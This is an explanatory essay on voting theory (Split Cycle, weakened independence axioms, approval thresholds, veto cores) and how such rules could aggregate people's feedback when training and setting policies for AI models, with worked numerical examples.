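Holliday and Kelley explain this behaviour with their advantage-standard model. The advantage of x over y depends only on how voters rank those two options, and could be x's lead in votes. The group places x above y when this advantage exceeds a standard, which may depend on the rest of the ballots. They compare the standard to an exam pass mark that depends on how the rest of the class performed.

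Under Split Cycle, the standard for x over y comes from the strongest chain of victories leading back from y to x. In the example, the comparisons have to meet these standards:

| Comparison | Votes in favour | Must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over d | 81 | 67 | Kept |
| b over c | 80 | 67 | Kept |
| a over b | 72 | 67 | Kept |
| d over a | 67 | 72 | Discarded |
| b over d | 61 | 67 | Discarded |
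| a over c | 52 | 67 | Discarded |

A bare majority is enough if no chain leads back. A fixed quota sets the same standard for every pair, even if the ballots contain no cycle.

A three-voter example shows why the standard might need to vary. Suppose the voters rank the options abc, bac and cab. Majorities put a above b, b above c and a above c, so there is no cycle and no obvious reason to leave any pair unsettled. If the second voter swaps a and c, the ballots become Condorcet's three rankings. The three options are symmetric in these rankings, so a fair rule without cycles can't place any of them above another. The same two voters prefer a to b in both cases, so a rule that satisfies strict independence must also leave a and b unsettled in the first case.

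*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* proposes Coherent IIA, a weaker version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose that a rule places x above y, and the ballots then change without altering anyone's preference between the two. The rule must still place x above y if the change only removes other options or reduces the majorities on other pairs. Such changes can't create or strengthen a cycle. If the change does create or strengthen a cycle, the rule may stop placing x above y, but it may not place y above x.

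Split Cycle meets this condition and five others:

- It treats voters alike and options alike.
- It always leaves some option unbeaten.
- Duplicating every ballot doesn't overturn a verdict.
- In a vote on two options, extra support never hurts.
- Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

Split Cycle places x above y whenever another rule that meets all six conditions does. A safe quota fails only the last condition, because it depends on x's share of the vote instead of its lead. With three options, for example, suppose 67 of 100 voters prefer x to y, which just meets the quota. Adding ten pairs of voters with opposite rankings leaves x's lead at 34 votes, but x now has 77 of 120 votes and needs 81. Someone who wants a threshold to measure consensus may think x should now fail, since ten more people oppose it.

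Even if independence is weakened, a rule that satisfies it and produces a full ranking still concentrates power. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1987 theorem by Nick Baigent about rules that produce a full ranking, respect unanimity and never reverse the order of two options unless someone changes their mind about that pair. With four or more options, every such rule gives someone a veto. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method give nobody a veto, so they must sometimes reverse the order of two options when nobody has changed their mind about that pair.

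Transitive strict preference is still possible without an oligarchy. The "covering" rule places x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. Holliday and Kelley show that this rule fits their model, has transitive strict preferences and gives nobody a veto. But it can leave many pairs unsettled. For the 100 voters, it places b above c and settles no other pair.

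### Simple majority is enough when cycles cannot arise

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, ask which rule works best when voters' preferences have some structure. They assume a very large electorate and require a rule to:

- respect unanimity;
- treat voters alike and options alike;
- produce a clear winner, except in rare ties;
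- keep the same winner when losing options drop out, which is their version of independence;
- give no group of voters a reason to lie.

Simple majority meets all these conditions exactly when the rankings that voters might hold never include three rotated rankings of the same three options. This is true if voters rank candidates by distance from their own position on a left–right scale, or if every set of three includes a divisive candidate whom nobody ranks second. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that no other rule meets all the conditions for any set of possible rankings, which extends May's theorem beyond two options.

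Suppose a rule let 40 supporters of y defeat 60 supporters of x. Since the rule treats both options alike, 40 supporters of x would also defeat 60 supporters of y. But then 20 of the 60 supporters of y could make y win by pretending to prefer x, because y would be left with 40 declared supporters against 60. With more than two options, independence reduces the problem to pairs.

A high quota fails the requirement for a clear winner, as one of their examples illustrates. They use the 2016 Republican primaries and imagine that voters hold these preferences:

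| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 25% | Kasich, Rubio, Trump |

Trump wins if people vote only for their favourite, although 60 per cent prefer each of the other two to him. Kasich wins under simple majority, beating Trump with 60 per cent and Rubio with 65. A two-thirds quota settles none of these comparisons, so all three candidates are unbeaten. The quota doesn't improve consistency here, because nobody ranks Kasich last and so simple majority can't produce a cycle among the three.

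The result also covers voters who submit false rankings that would create a cycle. If no candidate beats or ties with all the others, the extended rule draws a winner at random from the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it. Dasgupta and Maskin show that voters still have no incentive to lie, but they assume that any chance of a worse result is enough to deter a voter. Voters willing to gamble might create a cycle on purpose if they would gain a lot from one result and lose little from another.

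### How far common rules depart from independence

Arrow's conditions are all-or-nothing, so a rule fails independence whether it violates it in one election out of a thousand or in all of them. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each rule from 0 to 1 on a given set of ballots.

Their independence score measures how much the ranking of the remaining candidates changes when one candidate drops out. They remove each candidate in turn, apply the rule again, and count how many swaps of adjacent candidates separate the new ranking from the old one. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means that every removal reverses it completely.

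Their second score measures respect for majorities. They find the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the final ranking. If at least half agree, the score is 1. Otherwise, it is the number who agree divided by the number who disagree.

The researchers applied five rules to 1,070 Scottish local elections. Their results for one ward in Renfrewshire, where five candidates stood in 2022, were:

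| Rule | Independence | Respect for majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each top-two place | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each top-three place | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| First choices only | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

With five candidates, the removals could produce at most 30 swaps in total. The Borda count produced two, and the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates in rounds and transfers their votes, produced eight. Across all the Scottish elections, the Borda count most often had the highest score on both measures. It also did best on artificial ballots.

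However, Sana and colleagues did not test Split Cycle, ranked pairs or the Schulze method. In an election without majority cycles or ties, ranked pairs and the Schulze method would score 1 on both measures, because removing a candidate leaves the other majorities unchanged. When there is a cycle, no complete ranking can respect every majority. For the 100 voters above, ranked pairs scores 0.67 for independence and 0.49 for respect for majorities, while the Borda count scores 0.50 and 0.39. This is only one set of ballots, but it shows that the Borda count's success in Scotland doesn't make it the best rule in general.

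The scores apply only to rules that produce complete rankings, so they can't measure a quota rule. Sana and colleagues also don't treat a high score as proof of fairness. They point out that strict respect for majorities may conflict with giving large minorities some representation.

### Is a cycle a reason to look beyond the pair?

Defenders of strict independence worry about vote splitting and manipulation of the list of options. Dasgupta and Maskin value the condition largely because it prevents a candidate from losing merely because a similar one also stands. John Patty and Elizabeth Penn offer another defence, a proof that independence is equivalent to requiring that if one voter swaps two neighbouring options on a ballot, only the verdict on those two may change.

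*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* argues that this requirement repeats the mistake of assuming that only votes on a pair can matter to how that pair is ranked, which the paper calls "The Fallacy of IIA". In the three-voter example, a single swap of a and c creates a cycle, which is a good reason to reconsider whether a should rank above b.

Maskin has proposed a weaker condition that lets the ranking of two options depend on which others each voter places between them. Sana and colleagues report that he used a condition of this kind to single out the Borda count. But the Borda count is still vulnerable to vote splitting. Suppose three voters prefer a to c and two prefer c to a, so a wins. Then a new option, b, enters, and every voter ranks it immediately below c. The ballots are now three acb and two cba, and c beats a by seven points to six, although b loses to both.

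Coherent IIA prevents this if the rule also treats all voters equally, treats all options equally, and never makes an option do worse because it gained support. An unbeaten option then stays unbeaten when a new one enters, unless a majority prefers the new option to it. Split Cycle therefore keeps a unbeaten in the five-voter example, even though it doesn't satisfy strict independence.

Split Cycle can still reward people for adding an option. Without c on the 100 voters' ballots, a would beat b with 72 votes, d would beat a with 67, and b would beat d with 61. Split Cycle would discard b's victory over d, so d would win. If a's supporters then nominate c, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats d, all with more votes than d gets against a. Split Cycle therefore discards d's victory over a, and a wins. Under a fixed quota, a new option can beat existing ones, but it can't undo one existing option's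 defeat by another.

How much this matters depends on who controls the list of options. If nominations close before anyone knows how people will vote, a's supporters can't easily tell whether adding c will help them, so Split Cycle's ability to settle more pairs is probably worth the loss of strict independence. If people can add options after seeing polls or earlier ballots, the case for a fixed quota and a limit on the number of options is stronger.

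## Apply the threshold to the values an AI system should follow

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, already combine many people's judgements. A threshold could apply at three points:

- **Comparisons of outputs.** Raters read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce more of what raters prefer.
- **Votes on written principles.** Participants vote on statements such as "the assistant should not diagnose illnesses", and the developer trains the model to follow those that pass.
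- **Limits on acceptable behaviour.** People say which behaviours they could accept, and the developer rules out the others.

Comparisons can produce cycles, and principles can contradict one another if they are logically linked. Limits need an approval threshold, which avoids cycles but has other weaknesses.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists further decisions that the public could share, including whether to build a system, which data to train it on and whether to release it. The paper suggests a procedure based on the median answer when the group must agree on a number, such as the highest acceptable error rate. A simple majority is enough for such a choice by Black's result, provided that people prefer numbers closer to their own.

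### Arrow's theorem and a single system for everyone

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no voting procedure can align one AI system with everyone's values while respecting democratic norms. He also cites Amartya Sen's theorem that a group cannot always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's right to decide private matters. He infers that a system aligned with everyone would sometimes override a user's private choices. Mishra concludes that developers should disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

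Arrow's theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it applies when a group needs a full ranking, and an AI system only needs a response to each prompt. With a short list of responses and enough voters, a high quota always leaves one response unbeaten and gives nobody a veto. Building a separate system for each user group doesn't avoid the theorem either, because the members of each group also disagree, and a system may affect people who never use it.

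Sen's theorem is a more serious problem for a quota rule, because no one can decide anything alone under such a rule. The remedy is to keep private matters out of the vote, for example by letting each user choose how bluntly the assistant discusses their health. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe methods that adapt a model to each user, but warn that these may reinforce the views a user already holds.

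Vincent Conitzer and co-authors were more hopeful than Mishra. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), they argued that social choice theory offers workable ways to combine conflicting feedback, even if each involves a compromise. Bachmann and colleagues credit them with proposing that developers apply explicit voting rules to raters' feedback.

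By 2026, researchers were asking which compromises existing systems already make. Halpern's survey identifies the voting rule implicit in standard training methods. Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often a system violates conditions such as unanimity, because perfect compliance is unrealistic for a complex system whose outputs are partly random. A system that ignores stakeholders fails unanimity, since it may choose y over x even when every stakeholder prefers x. Bachmann and colleagues say such a system may be "an even more extreme form of dictatorship", but it has no dictator in Arrow's sense, because none of the stakeholders controls it.

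### The voting rule hidden in reward models

The usual way to train a model on raters' comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first builds a reward model, which gives each response a score r, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The scores typically come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer x to y is

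1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

A score puts all responses in a single order, so it can't reproduce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this limit to classify human preferences by whether any reward model could represent them.

When raters disagree, the reward model's scores have to be a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with complete data and no limits on the scores, the model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does. At the best-fitting scores, each response's average predicted share of the vote equals its actual average share. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so responses with higher actual averages get higher scores.

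This rule has no dictator, but it shares the Borda count's vulnerability to added options. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 raters prefer response x to response y. Now add z, a clumsy paraphrase of y that everyone ranks immediately below it:

| Response | Share against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x | 60% against y, 60% against z | 60% |
| y | 40% against x, 100% against z | 70% |
| z | 40% against x, 0% against y | 20% |

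The reward model now scores y above x, although no rater has changed their mind about x and y. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models because these models readily generate many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone must then decide how to measure resemblance.

A safe quota would not reverse the verdict, but the paraphrase would raise the quota from 501 votes to 667, leaving the choice between x and y unsettled.

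A developer could not add a two-thirds rule just by discarding every comparison on which fewer than two-thirds of raters agree, because the reward model would still score every response and so rank the pairs that the threshold had left unsettled. Many developers instead replace a split among raters with the majority's answer, which makes the reward model rank responses by how many other responses they beat.

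A trained model may score two responses in the wrong order even when everyone prefers the same one. In practice, the same parameters determine the scores of all responses, so adjusting them to fit other comparisons can reverse the order of this pair. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A high threshold for the votes therefore does not guarantee that the trained model's scores will match them.

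Training can also magnify a narrow majority. In the standard theoretical solution, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the response's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. If 51 per cent of raters prefer x to y and there are no other responses, the two scores differ by about 0.04. With β at 100, training makes x about 55 times as likely relative to y as it was before.

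Another approach keeps the comparisons and randomises the model's choice using a maximal lottery. This is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average when the two are compared. For Condorcet's three rankings, it gives each option a probability of one-third. If one response beats all the others by simple majority, the lottery always chooses it.

Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries also have the best possible worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction when each rater makes one comparison and answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But a lottery gives different users different answers to the same question, which may be acceptable for a poem but is harder to defend for medical advice.

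### Five policies and 1,000 stakeholders

Suppose that 1,000 stakeholders compare five policies for how an assistant should handle political questions. To rule out cycles, the pairwise quota must exceed four-fifths, so a policy needs at least 801 votes to beat another. With a quota of 667, five equal camps with rotated rankings could produce a cycle in which each policy loses to another by 800 votes to 200. A developer who followed each of these votes could retrain the assistant five times and end up with the original policy.

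Comparing individual responses makes the problem worse. If the developer samples 16 responses to each prompt, the safe quota is 938, and 63 people can block any comparison. With 1,000 or more responses, only unanimity is safe, and the same holds for the full space of possible responses, which Halpern and colleagues call "effectively unbounded". Raters also see only a few of the possible pairs, so a quota based on votes cast is unsafe at any level.

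There are three practical ways to avoid such high quotas:

- **Shorten the list.** With three policies, 667 votes are enough.
- **Describe policies by a few settings.** If policies differ only in how cautious they are, and each stakeholder prefers levels closer to their favourite, 501 votes are enough for any number of levels. With two settings, such as caution and length, 667 are enough if people prefer combinations closer to their favourite. With twenty independent settings, Greenberg's theorem requires 953.
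- **Ask what is acceptable.** An approval threshold can't produce a cycle, however many policies there are.

A lower quota may be safe if stakeholders' preferences are similar enough, but the developer should survey them before relying on it.

### Cycles in preference data for language models

Several studies from 2026 report cycles in language models' own choices or in measures of their performance. These cycles aren't in majorities of human raters, so the studies can't show how often a two-thirds vote among people would produce a cycle.

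*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures as voters. It uses six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output, to compare models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Three measures at a time vote on which of two models is better. The study found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counts if any three models form a cycle under any of the 20 possible sets of three measures, which is an easy condition to meet. Requiring all three measures to agree would have prevented every cycle.

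*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles in a comparison of four models, but one model clearly beat the other three. The paper says cycles are more likely with larger and more varied sets of models.

Language models can also act as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had them compare answers to the same question and counted how often a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied 20 models and found that more capable ones were less likely to have cyclic preferences among questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.60 without the six models that most strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position.

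Random error alone does not explain these inconsistencies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' choices fit a single ranking with random errors, and found significant departures for every combination of model and dataset. When asked whom a driverless car should sacrifice, for example, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

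The quota formula assumes that no rater supports every link of a cycle, so it can fail when raters are inconsistent. If 50 of 1,000 raters support every link of the same five-option cycle, the other 950 can split into five groups of 190, each rejecting a different link, which gives every link 810 votes. The safe quota therefore rises from 801 to 811. If all the raters are copies of one model with a cyclic preference, every link can have unanimous support, and no quota can prevent the cycle. A developer who uses models as raters should test each one for cycles before counting its votes.

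### Approval thresholds and collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies votes on which options a society should permit. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The group may then accept any number of options, including none, and leave the choice among them for later. The paper calls this collective consent.

They prove that approval thresholds are the only rules that meet four conditions:

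- **Independence of other options.** The verdict on an option depends only on which voters accept it.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if voters swap ballots.
- **Approval monotonicity.** An accepted option stays accepted if another voter comes to find it acceptable.
- **Equality.** Two options get the same verdict if every voter values them equally.

By independence, the verdict on option x depends only on who accepts x, and by anonymity it depends only on how many do. Approval monotonicity means that if 667 acceptances are enough, so are 668. Each option therefore needs some minimum number of acceptances. This minimum is the same for x and y because, when every voter values them equally, equality requires the same verdict on both, however many voters accept them.

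The theorem also covers rules that accept everything or nothing, and it gives no reason to choose two-thirds over any other share. Dong and colleagues suggest that some decisions may need 90 per cent and others only 40.

### How the veto cores protect a minority

An approval threshold counts objections without considering whether the objectors have anything in common. Suppose that ten stakeholders judge five policies:

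| Stakeholders | Acceptable, best first | Unacceptable, worst last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, e | d, b |
| 2 and 3 | a, b, d, e | c |
| 4 | b, c, e | d, a |
| 5 | a, b, c, e | d |
| 6 and 7 | a, b, c, d, e | None |
| 8, 9 and 10 | a, b, c, d | e |

Seven people accept d and seven accept e, so both pass a two-thirds threshold. But the three people who reject e all consider it the worst policy, while those who reject d disagree about which other policies are better. If e exposes a religious minority to abuse, for instance, the threshold does not protect that minority.

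Dong and colleagues propose the Disapproval Veto Core, which adapts an idea by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option if all its members reject it and the share of options that they all prefer to it is greater than

1 − (size of the group / number of voters).

Three of the ten stakeholders can block a policy if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the policies to it. Stakeholders 8, 9 and 10 block e because they all prefer the other four policies to it, which is 80 per cent of the five. No group can block d. Three stakeholders object to it, but the only policies all three prefer to d are c and e, which is 40 per cent.

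The Disapproval Veto Core doesn't ensure wide support. If all ten people ranked the policies identically and rejected every one, their favourite would still pass, because nobody would prefer another policy to it. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which replaces the number of voters in the formula with the number who accept the policy. This rule also blocks any policy that nobody accepts.

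The stricter rule blocks c. Stakeholders 2 and 3 prefer 80 per cent of the policies to it, which is not more than the 80 per cent that the first rule requires from two people in ten. Under the second rule, they need only more than 75 per cent, because eight people accept c. The results are:

| Policy | Acceptances | Two-thirds threshold | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
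| a | 9 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| b | 9 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| c | 8 | Accepted | Accepted | Blocked |
| d | 7 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| e | 7 | Accepted | Blocked | Blocked |

The rule blocks c and accepts d, even though c has eight supporters and d has seven, because it gives more weight to two people with the same strong objection than to three who object for different reasons. Whether that is right depends on how serious the objections are, which rankings can't measure. Someone may rank a policy last because it threatens their safety or because they dislike its tone.

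With 1,000 stakeholders and five policies, a two-thirds approval threshold excludes a policy only if at least 334 people reject it. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, 201 people who all reject a policy and rank it last can block it. Under the stricter rule, 167 are enough, even if everyone else accepts the policy.

New objectors can weaken existing ones under the Disapproval Veto Core. If five more people joined the ten stakeholders, stakeholders 8, 9 and 10 would be only a fifth of the group and could no longer block e by themselves, even if all five newcomers rejected it. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoids this because people who reject an option don't increase the number who accept it.

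The stricter rule guarantees that at least half of the voters accept every option that passes. Dong and colleagues leave open whether a natural rule could guarantee two-thirds support. Tripling everyone's veto power in their family of veto cores would do so, but it would also let 10 per cent of voters exclude 30 per cent of the options. It is simpler to accept an option only if it passes the Approval-Weighted Veto Core and at least two-thirds of voters accept it. In the example, a, b and d meet both conditions.

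A further step removes options when clearly better ones are available. It compares options in pairs, ignoring voters who accept both, and keeps the smallest group in which every option beats all those outside it. Here it would keep a and b, because each beats d by two votes to one. Dong and colleagues designed this step mainly to remove the other options when there are some that everyone accepts. When no option is acceptable to everyone, as here, the step can use the opinions of three people to exclude a policy that seven accept.

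The paper assumes that voters are honest, but groups can gain by coordinating under both veto rules. For example, stakeholders 1, 4 and 5 could block d by all pretending to consider it the worst policy.

### Results from five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on 1,048 sets of ballots. They compared the Disapproval Veto Core with a majority threshold, which accepts every option that at least half of the voters accept:

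| Subject of the votes | Number of votes | Majority threshold accepts an option the Disapproval Veto Core would block | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option with less than half support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Artificial ballots | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Priorities for kidney transplants | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Driverless-car dilemmas | 60 | 0 | 60 |

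The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any dataset, but its definition guarantees this, so the other rules' failure rates are more useful. The majority threshold ignored a cohesive minority in about 16 per cent of the votes on AI responses. A two-thirds threshold would do so no more often, because every option it accepts also passes the majority threshold.

In 175 of the 319 votes on AI responses, at least one response was acceptable to everyone. In 150 of those 175 votes, the majority threshold also accepted responses that someone had rejected, and the Approval-Weighted Veto Core did so in 132. This may not matter if the developer then chooses a response that everyone accepts, but neither rule requires that.

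The AI responses are the most relevant data, since real people ranked four responses to each prompt and could flag any as unacceptable. The researchers left out prompts with no flags and treated every unflagged response as acceptable, although flagging was optional. The transplant and driving results depend more on modelling, because the researchers generated the options at random and inferred which ones each voter would accept. The voters in the driving dataset were 137 countries, each represented by a model of its residents' choices.

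### Mixing policies to satisfy more people

An AI system answers many requests, so it can follow different policies at different times. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia, applies voting rules to all the policies a system could follow. Because there are infinitely many, it uses volume, not a count, to measure the share of them that a stakeholder likes.

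Suppose an assistant can refuse a risky request, answer it partly or answer it fully. A policy sets the probability of each response, so the possible policies form a triangle. Each of three stakeholders favours a different response and wants the assistant to give it as often as possible. If each stakeholder approves only the quarter of the triangle they like best, they require their favourite response at least half the time, and no policy satisfies all three. If each approves the four-ninths they like best, they require it at least a third of the time, and giving each response a third of the time satisfies everyone.

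Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, start instead from a fixed list of options and ask whether some mixture meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. One of their examples has three options, which three stakeholders value as follows:

| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
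| Value of option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Value of option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Minimum average** | **0.6** | **0.7** | **0.3** |

Each option by itself is rejected by at least one stakeholder. But if the system uses the three options 25, 60 and 15 per cent of the time, the stakeholders' averages are 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, which meet all three standards.

Stakeholders don't have to reveal these numbers. The method proposes a mixture and asks people whether they accept it. When someone refuses, it asks further yes-or-no questions to learn which mixtures that person would accept. It then proposes a mixture that meets all the standards it has learned, and continues until all stakeholders accept one or it can prove that no such mixture exists. In the worst case, the number of questions that any always-correct method must ask grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

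Alamdari and colleagues judge a policy relative to the other possible policies, whereas Choo and colleagues let stakeholders set a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum gives better protection when most of the available policies are bad. However, Choo and colleagues require unanimity, so one person with an impossible standard can block every mixture. Agreement is also impossible if two reasonable people each want a different option at least 60 per cent of the time.

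A two-thirds version would remove individual vetoes, but it may be hard to compute. Choo and colleagues show that finding the mixture that the most stakeholders accept is NP-hard, even when everyone's values and standards are known.

Both approaches also assume that people care only about averages, but a stakeholder may object to any chance of a particular harm. If a system sends 90 per cent of requests to a risky model and 10 per cent to a safe one, the average may look acceptable to someone who would never accept the worst result.

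### Who counts, who writes the options and what happens by default

**Who counts as a stakeholder.** Bachmann and colleagues include everyone whom a system affects, but leave open how to identify these people and how much weight to give each of them. These choices can decide the result. Suppose 90 per cent of an assistant's users accept a policy, but only 30 per cent of other affected people do. On a panel of 600 users and 400 others, 660 people would accept it, short of the 667 needed for a two-thirds threshold. On a panel of 700 users and 300 others, 720 would accept it, and the policy would pass. Bachmann and colleagues would let a deliberative council with expert advisers settle such questions, but someone still has to choose the council.

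Under a veto core, whoever writes the options can influence which policies are blocked. In the ten-stakeholder example, adding a sixth policy that everyone rejects and ranks last would stop e from being blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. The three objectors would then prefer only four of the six policies to e, or 67 per cent, and they need more than 70 per cent to block it. Adding two such policies would also protect e under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. Extra options don't affect the result under an approval threshold, because it applies to each policy separately. If a group uses a veto core, the developer shouldn't be able to add options alone.

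A deployed assistant needs a default for when no policy reaches the threshold, even if that default is refusing to answer. Choo and colleagues note that stakeholders often judge proposals against the current system. A group that the current system treats badly may therefore accept a proposal that is only slightly better.

Training creates another default, because under the formula e^(βr) a response that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, even if every stakeholder wants it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing what the system does with and without stakeholders' input. If stakeholders prefer the result without their input, the procedure has failed.

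If several policies pass, somebody must also choose among them. With a, b and d all accepted, the developer could pick whichever is cheapest to run. Stakeholders who want a say in that choice need to agree on a second rule before the first vote.
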